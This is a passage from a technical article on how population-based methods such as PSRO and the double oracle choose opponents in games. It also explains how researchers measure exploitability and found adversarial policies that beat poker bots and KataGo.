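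Keeping only the best responses reduces the number of agents to store. But most strategies for a game like chess involve absurd moves, so a response can beat a random mixture of them without being prepared for a competent opponent. A random mixture over an enormous number of strategies is also close to the even mixture, for the same reason as in the disc game, so the learner would face almost the same opponent on every draw.

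### How many draws does it take?

If one strategy is the only best response to a mixture, it remains so when the weights change slightly. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for finite games. The strategy's payoff against the mixture exceeds the next-best strategy's by some margin, and this margin changes in proportion to the change in the weights, so a small enough change can't eliminate it. The space of mixtures therefore divides into regions, each with its own best response. For the pool of A, B and D, the best response is A in one region and E in another.

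If a region makes up a share c of the space, the probability of hitting it at least once in k draws is

1 − (1 − c)^k

With a share of 1 per cent and 100 draws, this chance is about 63 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes 299 draws, the same number as for testing an agent against randomly chosen opponents, but here each draw requires training a new agent. In the largest game that Zhang and colleagues used, one training run takes 2.4 million steps of play, so 299 runs would take more than 700 million steps.

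We can also use the formula in reverse. If 299 random mixtures of a pool all have best responses that are already in the pool, we can be 95 per cent confident that the same is true of at least 99 per cent of its mixtures. In the two-handed game, the pool of left-hand moves would pass this test every time, because the region for the right-hand moves has a share of zero.

As the pool grows, a random mixture becomes less likely to give most of its weight to one agent. For a pool of n agents, the probability that a single agent gets more than half the weight is n/2^(n−1), which is 75 per cent for three agents, 2 per cent for ten and about one in 18 million for thirty. An opponent that exploits one agent's weakness may therefore be nearly impossible to find by training against random mixtures of a large pool, although training against that agent alone would find it immediately.

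Near-duplicates make this worse. If the pool contains ten copies of B instead of one, the condition for E to be the best response is the same, except that b is now the combined weight of the copies. The share of mixtures that lead to E falls from 22.5 per cent to 0.23 per cent. Counting identical agents once avoids this, as does using a Dirichlet distribution with smaller parameters, which more often gives most of the weight to a few agents.

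In some games, any method that adds best responses to mixtures of the pool needs a long search. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, describe a game in which each player secretly chooses a number, one binary digit at a time. The larger number scores 1, or 2 if it is larger by exactly one. If M is the largest number in a mixture, the best response is at most M + 1, because anything larger would lose the bonus against M. The pool's largest number can therefore rise by at most one per addition, whichever mixture we choose. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose the largest number allowed. With 20 digits, a pool that starts at zero needs more than a million additions to reach that number.

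This game has no cycles, so hidden cycles can't explain the delay. Without the bonus, every number above M is a best response. Randomizing the mixture wouldn't help, but randomizing the oracle's choice would. An oracle that always returned M + 1 would still need a million additions, while one that chose among the best responses at random would need about 14 on average.

Zhang and Sandholm note that the double oracle usually converges quickly in practice. Even in games with too many positions to list, it often reaches strong play after only tens or hundreds of repetitions.

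### When best responses are only approximate

In large games the oracle is usually a reinforcement learning program, which may miss the best response even when it trains against the right mixture. If it finds the best response one time in ten, a region with a 1 per cent share is as hard to find as a region with a 0.1 per cent share would be for an exact oracle, and the probability of success in 100 draws falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent.

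According to the survey by Bighashdel and colleagues, PSRO with equilibrium responses still converges in finite games if the oracle has a non-zero chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists, though this may take a very large number of repetitions. When training finds no improvement, it is unclear whether none exists or training missed it. The survey mentions that Oliehoek and colleagues use the term "resource-bounded" equilibrium for a mixture that nobody has beaten with the resources available.

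*Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) similarly calls its result an empirical equilibrium, because there is no formal bound on how far its learned responses fall short of the best. Its method stops when the value of the pool's equilibrium no longer changes much. The exception is a final result of zero captures, which proves that the equilibrium is genuine if the estimated payoffs are accurate. The value of the game can't fall below zero, so a learned response that holds the opponent to zero captures must be a best response. The other player's oracle is exact because it checks every policy in a finite library.

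Training data can also limit which strategies a program learns. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) save computation by recording matches in which every player uses the current mixture, and training all the new responses on the same recordings. If no agent in the mixture plays a certain opening, the recordings contain none of the positions that follow it, so the program can't learn whether the opening is good. Drawing different mixtures of the same agents wouldn't add those positions. The researchers instead changed some of the players' moves while recording. With a targeted version of this method, they came close to the accuracy of ordinary PSRO with far fewer matches.

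An inexact oracle can occasionally be an advantage. Many programs train against a sample of opponents from the mixture. In the disc game, ten opponents sampled from the equal mixture of three agents can't include equal numbers of each, so their average position is never at the centre and an exact response to them always lies on the rim. The double oracle would then find new agents, whereas training against the whole mixture would have made it stop.

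Something similar could happen in the two-handed game. When the weights of the left-hand moves are nearly equal, the best left-hand move gains almost nothing, and a learning program might return a right-hand move instead. Random mixtures could then find the rest of the second cycle. But this would depend on how the program happens to choose between nearly equal options.

Experiments confirm that approximate responses can change which method works best. In *Virtual Double Oracle*, Wang and colleagues compared ways of assigning weights when a new strategy joins the pool. Their method gives each strategy the weight it would have earned against the opponent's entire past play, while an older method resets all weights to be equal. With exact best responses in Leduc poker, the new method had lower exploitability. The researchers then simulated two kinds of error, either by replacing an average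 of one move in ten with a random move or by responding to a sample of ten opponents. With either kind of error, the new method did worse than the older one. They think it relied too heavily on early, inaccurate responses. Reducing the influence of past play improved the results.

### Choosing among random candidates

One way to train against more random mixtures is to use a single neural network that takes the mixture as an input and responds to it. Liu, Lanctot and colleagues (2022) did this in *Simplex Neural Population Learning*, drawing the mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution. They report that the extra practice produced stronger pools without additional computation. But they still trained the pool's members against equilibria and did not add the responses to random mixtures to the pool. The improvement came from skills that the shared network transferred between tasks, so it doesn't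 show that adding responses to random mixtures would improve a pool.

Zhang and colleagues' method, Global PSRO, uses a shared network for a more direct test. They first show why information from the pool alone isn't enough. A rule can calculate a mixture, such as the equilibrium or the even mixture, from the pool's payoff matrix. For any such rule, any starting strategy and any number N, they prove that there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy, even with exact best responses.

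The proof constructs the game in response to the rule's choices. Whenever the rule chooses a mixture that the existing strategies don't exploit enough, the proof adds a strategy that is the best response to that mixture, was not a best response to any earlier mixture, and beats every strategy already in the game. If this continues until there are N strategies, the last one beats all the others and is the equilibrium, but the rule reaches it only at the end. If it stops sooner, the rule is stuck without an equilibrium. The construction is possible because the pool's matrix places so few limits on how a new strategy could perform.

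The theorem doesn't directly apply to random mixtures, because it assumes that the rule always chooses the same mixture for a given matrix. Someone who knew the random numbers in advance could still build a bad game for them, but training with other random numbers might do well in that game. Zhang and Sandholm's number game is a bigger problem, because training is slow there whatever the random numbers are.

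In each round of Global PSRO, the researchers form 16 mixtures, one from an ordinary rule such as the equilibrium and 15 at random, and train a response to each. They then estimate what population exploitability would be if each response were added to the pool, and add the one that makes it lowest. The estimate requires training opponents from outside the pool, so it provides information that the payoff matrix lacks. The researchers also add the opponent they trained while evaluating the chosen response.

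The pool of A, B and D shows why the second phase matters. Suppose we draw 15 random mixtures and leave out the equilibrium. There is a 98 per cent chance that E is the response to at least one of them. If we then picked one of the 15 responses at random, we would choose E only 22.5 per cent of the time. But adding E reduces population exploitability from 0.075 to zero, while adding another copy of A leaves it unchanged. With an accurate estimate of population exploitability, we would therefore select E whenever it was among the responses.

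Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the number of strategies their method has to add in some of the games that defeat an ordinary rule. With exact best responses, K mixtures per round and an equilibrium that uses S strategies, the expected number is at most

2 + 2S / (1 − (1 − c)^(K−1))

and never more than N − 1. Here c is a lower limit on the share of random mixtures that lead to any given strategy still missing from the equilibrium. The denominator is the probability that at least one of the K − 1 random mixtures does so.

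If the equilibrium is a single strategy, c is 1 per cent and K is 16, the bound is about 16 additions. If c is 0.01 per cent, the bound rises to more than 1,300, which is no help in a game with 100 strategies. The theorem also covers only specially constructed games, and c is unknown in realistic games.

The researchers tested the method on poker games, Liar's Dice and Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards to win prizes. The table gives estimated population exploitability for 13-card Goofspiel. All the methods had the same number of steps of play, and each figure is an average of four runs.

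| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million steps | 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| Responses to the equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| Responses to the even mixture | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| Best rival with a shared network | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |

The rival with a shared network led at first, but Global PSRO finished with by far the lowest figure, so sharing a network doesn't explain the whole improvement. In Kuhn poker, responses to the equilibrium did slightly better than Global PSRO, which the researchers attribute to the game's small size.

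The figures for Goofspiel are estimates, because exact values would take too much computation. Between 76.8 and 96 million steps, the estimated population exploitability of Global PSRO rose from 0.056 to 0.084. The true value can't rise as a pool grows, so the increase must be estimation error. The final gap of about 0.15 between Global PSRO and the equilibrium responses is several times larger than this error.

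The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time in the smaller games to see which mattered. Results suffered most when they dropped the random mixtures and responded only to the equilibrium, and when they kept all the candidates but chose among them at random. The second change comes close to the 2019 suggestion, because 15 of the 16 candidates are responses to random mixtures. Drawing random mixtures only from near the equilibrium also gave worse results than drawing them from the whole space. Random mixtures were therefore a useful source of candidates, but most of their value depended on testing the candidates against opponents from outside the pool.

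## Do other ways of choosing opponents find them better?

A developer limited to a few dozen agents has to choose each new one carefully. In 2010, Jordan, Schvartzman and Wellman studied this choice as the strategy exploration problem, the problem of deciding which strategy to add next so that a small pool represents the full game well. The best response to the pool's equilibrium can be a poor choice, even though it is the obvious candidate. *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang and Wellman, 2023) mentions a case from 2009 in which adding such responses approached the true equilibrium so slowly that adding even random strategies would have sped up the search substantially.

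Global PSRO tests several candidates against opponents from outside the pool, which takes a lot of computation. Most other methods change whom the new agent trains against, what it is rewarded for, or what kind of program learns.

### Training on strengths

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed the rectified Nash response in 2019. In each round, this method computes the pool's equilibrium and trains a new version of every agent with a positive weight in that equilibrium. Each agent trains only against the equilibrium members it beats or ties with, in proportion to their weights.

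The disc game shows why ignoring weaknesses might help. Suppose three agents stand 0.5 from the centre, a third of a turn apart, and training moves each one 0.1 in the direction that improves its result fastest. If an agent trains against the one it beats, it moves outwards, to about 0.59 from the centre. If it trains against the one that beats it, it moves along the edge of the triangle formed by the three agents, towards the one it already beats, and ends up about 0.42 from the centre. Its results then match those of a mixture of two old agents, so it adds nothing to the gamescape. If all three agents moved this way and replaced their old versions, the gamescape would shrink.

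This argument depends on the learner taking small steps. An exact best response lies on the rim no matter where the learner started. Each of the three agents serves as the opponent once whether learners respond to strengths or to weaknesses, so exact best responses would produce the same three new agents under either rule.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the method on two games. One was a version of Blotto with 10 coins and three areas, in which the player who took more areas won. The other was differentiable Lotto, in which players placed servers on a plane to attract nine customers, who favoured the nearest servers. To compare two finished pools, the researchers calculated the value of the game in which each side plays the best mixture of its own agents.

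The rectified pools beat those from self-play, responses to the equilibrium and responses to the even mixture across a wide range of training budgets. In Lotto, the rectified method was also the only one whose gamescape grew in every round. Self-play came last, partly because the comparison used only its final agent. When the researchers kept all of its agents, self-play slightly outperformed the equilibrium and even-mixture methods in Blotto.

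These results are still against finite pools, so a win against another method's pool puts no upper limit on the winner's exploitability. If the second pool contained every strategy in the game, the same calculation would give population exploitability with its sign reversed.

### A strategy that this rule misses

In *Pipeline PSRO*, McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020) found a game in which the rectified method never reaches an equilibrium. The game is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy that wins 70 per cent of its games against each of the other three, so the equilibrium is to play the fourth strategy every time.

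A pool that starts with rock adds paper and then scissors, and its equilibrium is then the equal mixture of the three. Rock now trains against an even mixture of rock and scissors, where rock scores 0.25 and the fourth strategy scores 0.2. Paper and scissors are likewise the best responses to their own training opponents, so the search stops. The double oracle would find the fourth strategy at once, because that strategy scores 0.2 against the equal mixture of all three moves, while each of the moves scores zero. The rectified method misses it because each move trains against opponents chosen for their weakness to that move, and the move scores better against them than the more general fourth strategy does.

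The counterexample follows the rule as Balduzzi and colleagues describe it in words. The formula in their algorithm is different. It pits every learner against the whole equilibrium but counts losses as zero, so a new agent v scores

p₁ max(φ(v, w₁), 0) + … + pₙ max(φ(v, wₙ), 0)

where pᵢ is the equilibrium weight of agent wᵢ. By this formula, rock scores about 0.17 and the fourth strategy 0.2, so the fourth strategy joins the pool. But if it won only 60 per cent of its games, it would score 0.1 and both versions of the rule would miss it.

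McAleer and colleagues also tested the rectified method on random games with 60 strategies and on Leduc poker. It rarely converged in the random games and never reached low exploitability in Leduc poker. Their own method keeps the double oracle's choice of opponents but saves time by training several agents at once. The agents form a queue, and each trains against the equilibrium of the agents ahead of it. Only the agent at the front can join the pool.

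They also proved a theorem that partly supports using the pool's equilibrium as the training target. If the pool lacks some strategies of a full-game equilibrium, at least one of the missing strategies at least breaks even against the pool's equilibrium. This is because the full-game equilibrium doesn't lose to any mixture, and the strategies it shares with the pool can't beat the pool's equilibrium, so the missing ones can't all lose to it. But the best response to the pool's equilibrium may be some other strategy, so a search that accepts any strategy that doesn't lose to it might find a missing one sooner.

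### Rewarding agents for being different

Other methods give the new agent a bonus for differing from the pool, in addition to its score against the mixture. In their survey of PSRO, Bighashdel and colleagues describe two kinds of bonus, which Liu and others defined in 2021. Response diversity is the distance between the new agent's row of results and the nearest point of the gamescape. Behavioural diversity measures differences in which situations the agents reach and which actions they take there.

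The difference matters in two-handed rock-paper-scissors, where training against random mixtures of the three left-hand moves never adds a right-hand move to the pool. Right rock ties with everything in the pool, so its payoff row is all zeros, like that of the equal mixture, and its response diversity is zero. But it gets a behavioural bonus because no agent in the pool uses its right hand. All six moves score zero against the pool's equilibrium, so even a tiny bonus would be enough to bring in a right-hand move.

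A behavioural bonus can also reward pointless novelty, such as a chess program that resigns on a different move each time. Balduzzi and colleagues measured diversity by results because they wanted to exclude "agents that lose in new and surprising ways", but response diversity doesn't exclude such agents either. The table compares two possible additions to the pool of A, B and D from the invented example. The full game also contains E and an agent that always resigns.

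| New agent | Results against A, B and D | Distance from the gamescape | Population exploitability after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | +0.3, 0, −0.3 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Always resigns | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.71 | 0.075 |

The agent that resigns is further from the gamescape than E, but adding it doesn't change population exploitability. In practice, the score against the training target, A, would prevent it from being chosen. E scores 0.3 against A and the agent that resigns scores −0.5, so the bonus would have to count almost six times as much as the score before the agent that resigns was chosen over E.

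This illustrates why Yao and colleagues call the case for enlarging the gamescape "somewhat deceptive". Their own bonus rewards an agent for being far from every mixture of the pool's strategies, rather than from every mixture of those strategies' results. This bonus would also favour the right-hand moves, but the agent that resigns would earn it too, because it isn't a mixture of A, B and D.

### Training against a less exact equilibrium

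An equilibrium of the pool gives no weight to agents that are useless against the pool, even if they would be useful against an outsider. Wang and Wellman describe training against this equilibrium as overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely. To counter this, they stop computing the equilibrium early. They start with equal weights, repeatedly shift weight towards agents that do better than average against the current mixture, and stop when exploitability within the pool falls below a chosen threshold.

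The table follows this process for A, B and D, with E in the full game.

| Weights of A, B and D | Exploitability within the pool | Full-game exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 53%, 26%, 21% | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 75%, 15%, 10% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 0.30 |

As the mixture approaches the pool's equilibrium, it loses the share of D that protects it from E. If we stop at the second row, the mixture is less than a third as exploitable as the exact equilibrium.

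Wang and Wellman found the same pattern in Leduc poker. Throughout training, their inexact mixtures were much less exploitable in the full game than the exact equilibria of the same pools. Their method also reached low exploitability sooner than the double oracle, fictitious play and an older method that guarantees every agent a minimum weight. Every threshold they tried gave a better final result than the double oracle, but raising the threshold too far made the results worse.

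They call this deliberate inexactness regularisation, and suggest that it works because it produces less exploitable training targets. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the invented example the exact equilibrium is the most exploitable target in the table but also the best one for finding E, since it gives E the largest advantage. The best response to equal weights is A, which the pool already has. Against the target in the second row, A and E do almost equally well, so a learning program could easily return A again.

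Wang and Wellman also tested the extreme case, training against the least exploitable mixture of the pool, but this was not the best target either. They think this mixture may change so little from round to round that the new agents become too similar. A player wants a safe mixture in a match, but a training target also has to expose something the pool lacks.

### Leagues with exploiters

In 2019, the StarCraft program AlphaStar used separate agents to search for weaknesses. Its main agents trained against themselves and past members of a league, with more games against the opponents they found difficult. The separate agents, called exploiters, trained to beat the current main agents or to find weaknesses in the league as a whole. They didn't have to be good all-round players, because their purpose was to expose weaknesses that the main agents could then fix.

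An exploiter trained against A alone could find E no matter how large the rest of the pool was, but only if its learning program had enough time.

Human players found some of the weaknesses that AlphaStar's training had missed. Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), a professional player who had lost five games to other versions of AlphaStar, won a live game in January 2019 against a version that preceded the final league. He repeatedly threatened its base with a few units carried by air, and the program kept turning its army around to deal with them. The final version ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players on the game's European server, but it still lost some games there. Some of those opponents may simply have played better, so the losses don't show how many such weaknesses remained. McAleer and colleagues note that AlphaStar's training isn't guaranteed to approach an equilibrium.

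### Opponents written as code

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces reinforcement learning with a language model that writes each new agent as a program. The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the rules of the game and either the source code of opponents from the pool's equilibrium or a summary of them. In the simplest version, the first program it writes joins the pool. In another, the model revises a losing program up to ten times and stops once the program at least breaks even. The most elaborate version uses AlphaEvolve, a system that generates many variants of a program and develops the best ones further.

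The researchers ran 20 rounds of this process on a game of 1,000 consecutive throws of rock-paper-scissors, where a player can look for patterns in the opponent's moves. They then tested the resulting mixtures against 43 programs written by people, most of them for competitions around the year 2000. The table gives wins minus losses per 1,000 throws.

| Method | Average result | Largest average loss to any of the 43 |
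|---|---|---|
| Code, with up to ten revisions | +160 | 38 |
| Code, with AlphaEvolve | +51 | 25 |
| Code, without information about opponents | +135 | 614 |
| PSRO with a neural network | −109 | 423 |
| Language model choosing every move | +193 | 67 |

Information about the pool made a large difference to the worst result but not to the average. A model given no information about its opponents still wrote programs that beat most of the test programs but lost heavily to one. Letting a language model choose every move gave the best average but required 1,000 calls to the model per game.

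In matches of 100 hands of Leduc poker, the AlphaEvolve version lost an average of 4.4 chips to a near-equilibrium player, while PSRO with a neural network lost 58.4. Against a player who always calls, the AlphaEvolve version won 110 chips and the near-equilibrium player won 62.

A language model can propose strategies that are missing from the pool, and therefore from its payoff matrix. The rules of two-handed rock-paper-scissors allow players to use their right hand, so a model given those rules could propose a right-hand move. That move breaks even against the left-hand equilibrium, so the version with revisions would accept it. By McAleer and colleagues' theorem, at least one missing equilibrium strategy always meets the standard for acceptance, but the model still has to propose it.

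The same knowledge complicates the test. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the model was probably trained on text about rock-paper-scissors strategies, and may have been trained on some of the test programs. Their measure of exploitability also covers only the test opponents, 43 in one game and three in the other. In Leduc poker, the worst result always came against the near-equilibrium player, which doesn't target weaknesses, so the loss of 4.4 chips may be a loose lower bound on exploitability. An opponent trained against the programs being tested could win more, especially if it could use their source code to predict any move they don't randomize.

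### Best responses from shared experience

If training each response took fewer matches, a developer could try more opponents in the same total number of matches. In Leduc poker, ordinary PSRO used 10,000 matches to train each of the two players' responses in each of 100 rounds, or two million in total. Bighashdel and colleagues' 2026 paper on joint experience halved this to one million by training both players' responses on the same recorded matches.

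The basic version did almost as well as PSRO in Kuhn poker, where the recordings covered the whole game, but it stopped improving in Leduc poker. Replacing 10 per cent of the recorded players' moves with random ones helped moderately, but replacing more than 40 per cent gave worse results than replacing none.

In the targeted version, which came close to PSRO's accuracy, each recorded player instead spent half of the time following the response it was currently learning. When the researchers also trained the players separately in every tenth round, the method equaled PSRO using about 1.1 million matches.

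In the targeted version, the learner therefore plays against opponents that have already begun to change their strategy. The researchers think this is why the targeted version progressed faster than ordinary PSRO in the early rounds.

They also proved a limit on the harm that changing the recorded moves can do. If the players follow another strategy a fraction δ of the time, and each learned response is within ε of the best one, the final mixture is an equilibrium to within

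ε + 2Rδ

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. But the best results came from δ = 0.5, for which the bound is at least R. No player can ever gain more than R by switching, so the theorem guarantees nothing for that setting. The case for the targeted version is therefore experimental.

### Are the comparisons fair?

Researchers often judge each method by the mixture that the method itself recommends. In their 2021 study of how to evaluate strategy exploration, Wang and colleagues showed that this can make one pool look better than another when both contain the same agents. Their example uses the following payoffs.

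| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| Strategy 2 | +0.1 | 0 | +2 |
| Strategy 3 | +3 | −2 | 0 |

The double oracle and fictitious play both start with strategy 1 and then add strategy 3.

| Method and round | Pool | Exploitability of the method's own mixture | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double oracle, round 2 | 1, 3 | 2 | 1.22 |
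| Fictitious play, round 2 | 1, 3 | 1.5 | 1.22 |
| Double oracle, round 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fictitious play, round 3 | 1, 3 | 1.37 | 1.22 |

In round 2, fictitious play looks better although the pools are identical. In round 3, it seems to improve only because it adds a second copy of strategy 3, which changes its mixture. Measuring population exploitability avoids both mistakes.

The choice of measure also changed the results for poker. In Leduc poker, the method that guarantees every agent a minimum weight seemed clearly better than the double oracle when the researchers judged each method by its own mixture, but the difference nearly disappeared when they used the equilibrium of each pool. When they applied the minimum-weight rule to both pools, the minimum-weight method came out ahead later in training, but by less than in the original comparison. In Kuhn poker, fictitious play still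 looked far from an equilibrium after 100 rounds when judged by its even mixture, although its pool already contained the strategies needed for an accurate solution.

Rankings also depend on when training stops. In the Goofspiel experiments with Global PSRO, responses to the even mixture were ahead of responses to the equilibrium at first but finished behind them. Researchers also measure computation in different units. Balduzzi and colleagues counted calls to the oracle but not the matches needed to fill in the payoff matrix. Hennes and colleagues emphasise calls to a language model, and Bighashdel and colleagues count training matches. A method can therefore appear efficient because the study leaves out the step that uses the most computation.

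Most of the evidence comes from small poker games and random tables, because researchers can compute exact best responses there. These games may not represent chess or Go, where Czarnecki and colleagues expect fewer cycles among the strongest players. In larger games, researchers usually have to rely on finite sets of opponents. McAleer and colleagues' method won 71 per cent of its games against existing programs for Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, but those programs couldn't beat even intermediate human players. Wang and Wellman tested their method on a computer security game with 2^100 possible combinations of actions, but they first reduced it to 125 sampled strategies, so their results for that game don't count any exploit outside the sample.

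Even an exact measure of exploitability can miss a hidden cycle. In two-handed rock-paper-scissors, the pool of left-hand moves already has a population exploitability of zero, so finding the right-hand moves can't improve a method's score. Finding them doesn't help in the comparison that Balduzzi and colleagues used for Blotto and Lotto either, because a pool with those moves and a pool without them can each guarantee a tie. The rectified method was also meant to find ways to exploit weak opponents, but McAleer and colleagues judged it by whether it reached an equilibrium. Their counterexample shows that it can fail to reach one, but doesn't measure how well it exploits weak opponents.

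## How can one search for an opponent that defeats a strong agent?

The most direct way is to freeze the agent and train an opponent solely to beat it. Because the agent no longer changes, it is part of the opponent's environment, and training becomes an ordinary one-player problem. If training found a best response, the opponent's winnings would measure the agent's exploitability. In practice, training may find a weaker strategy, so the winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability.

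The exploiters in AlphaStar's league also learned to defeat strong agents, but those agents kept improving during training. Here the agent has finished training, and the aim is to measure it.

### Poker programs that did well in competition

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, devised a cheap search for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a game with more than 10^160 decision points. They call it local best response because it looks only one action ahead. The attacker must be able to find out how the program would play every possible hand in the current situation. It then plays as follows:

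1. It lists the 1,326 pairs of private cards and gives equal probability to every pair the program could hold.
2. After each action by the program, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would have acted that way with those cards, and rescales the results to add up to one.
3. For each action of its own, it calculates its expected winnings if nobody bets again, allowing for the chance that the program folds at once.
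4. It takes the best action, or folds if none has a positive value.

Let w be the attacker's probability of winning the hand, and let c be the cost of calling. Calling is then worth w × pot − (1 − w) × c. If the program folds to a raise of a chips with probability f, the raise is worth

f × pot + (1 − f) × [w × (pot + a) − (1 − w) × (c + a)]

where the attacker recalculates w for the hands with which the program would not fold. The assumption that nobody bets again is usually false. That makes the attacker weaker, but its average winnings are still a valid lower bound.

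In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the top three programs finished very close together. Slumbot, in second place, lost 12 thousandths of a big blind per hand to the winner (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). Act1, in third place, lost an average of 17 thousandths to the other two. The table gives local best response's winnings in the same unit. In the "late" columns, local best response only checked or called in the first two of the four betting rounds.

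| Program | Fold or call only | Fold, call, bet the pot or all-in, late | 56 bet sizes | 56 bet sizes, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 2,429 | 3,302 |
| Full-cards program | −424 | −536 | 1,607 | 2,403 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750. Each of the four competition programs would lose at least four times as much to its worst opponent. The competition did not show this, because the programs shared a design and none of them searched for the others' mistakes. Most of the losses came from treating similar hands as identical, which saves memory.

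The bound depends heavily on how the tester sets up the search. For Slumbot, it ranges from 522 to 4,020. This greedy attacker usually does much better if it waits until the third round to bet, because otherwise it bets before it has seen enough cards.

Lisý and Bowling built the full-cards program without merging any hands, but it plans for only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and go all-in. When the attacker used only those actions, the attacker lost 536, although an exact best response limited to the same actions would have won 90. With 56 bet sizes, the attacker won 2,403, because the program had to treat each bet it had no plan for as one of the bets it did. A tester who had stopped after the first attempt might have thought the program was safe.

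Act1 looks less exploitable than Slumbot, which had beaten it in the competition. But both exploitability figures are lower bounds, so a better search could reverse the ranking.

### Learning the best response

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb specific to poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced that rule with a neural network that learns how promising each position is against the frozen agent. Before each move, their attacker samples hidden cards in proportion to their probability given the agent's past actions. It then simulates many continuations, choosing its own moves by tree search and taking the agent's replies from the agent's policy. The network trains further on the results of the games.

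The researchers first tested the method on seven small games where they could compute the exact value. Against rough approximations of an equilibrium, the method found between 95 and 99.9 per cent of that value. They also trained it against two Leduc poker players with almost the same exploitability, one of which always folded. The method took longer to learn to exploit the other player, so the learning curve gives an idea of how hard a weakness is to find.

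In Go, they attacked two versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing itself. The version that won only 23 per cent of the games between the two was harder to exploit. The attacker won about 20 per cent of its games against that version and about 40 per cent against the other.

The researchers then trained the attacker in stages, starting against AlphaZero with one simulation per move and working up to the full 800. The attacker's win rate rose to around 90 per cent, although Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, read the published curve as 90 per cent without search and 65 per cent at 800 simulations. On either reading, the earlier win rates of 20 and 40 per cent were low more because of how the attacker was trained than because of AlphaZero's strength.

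A more general method isn't always stronger. Against a reconstruction of Slumbot, the learned attacker won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand. That is more than local best response won when both could bet from the start, but less than a third of what local best response won when it waited until the third round to bet.

### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program and they expected it to be hard to exploit. They could feed any position to its neural network and see the output, and they could play as many games as they liked against a frozen copy, but they did not use the network's weights. During a game, the attacker could only place stones or pass.

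The attacker began as a network with random weights, which made it more likely to find weaknesses than to become a better version of KataGo. Unlike in ordinary self-play, it played against KataGo and learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Since a random player would lose every game to the finished program, the researchers first trained the attacker against an early, weak version. They moved on to a stronger version each time the attacker's win rate passed a threshold, and later increased the amount of search KataGo could do.

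The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, at a point where the scoring rule favoured the attacker. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when passing could not change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. They repeated the search against the patched program and found a different attack, which also worked against the original.

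The new attacker builds a small group of stones and induces KataGo to surround it, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

The table gives the attacker's results against the unpatched program. A visit is one step of KataGo's search, so with more visits the program examines more continuations before it moves.

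| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman above about 128 visits. The last two figures are accurate only to within about 12 percentage points, but even the lowest is well above 50%. At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps, but in five positions from games the attacker won, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

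Training this attacker took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. The amount matters because a Go program trained for long enough could beat KataGo by being better at the game. To establish that the attacker had instead found a specific weakness, the researchers needed to show that it was otherwise a poor player.

### Amateur, attacker and superhuman program

The attacker is a very poor player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points playing black and by 65.5 playing white. The researchers also let the public play it for a month on the Go server KGS, where it reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, after more than 2,300 games. It predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's, which put it at some disadvantage. The researchers doubt that a better model of people would have helped much, because the attack worked poorly even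 against some other versions of KataGo.

Amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. We can infer that KataGo beats amateurs from its general strength. Bots running a slightly older version without search ranked between 31st and 35th on KGS. The estimate that KataGo is superhuman with search relies on a chain of Elo comparisons between programs, which assumes that their results are transitive. Cycles like this one violate that assumption, but a novice is so much weaker than KataGo that the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

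The three therefore form the same cycle as in the invented example, with KataGo as A, the amateur as D and the attacker as E. Before the attack, the rating pool contained the amateurs' losses to KataGo but not the attacker. An amateur's win over a weak newcomer would have surprised nobody, but no rating could have predicted the newcomer's win over KataGo. Although people had been playing and studying KataGo since 2019, the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness.

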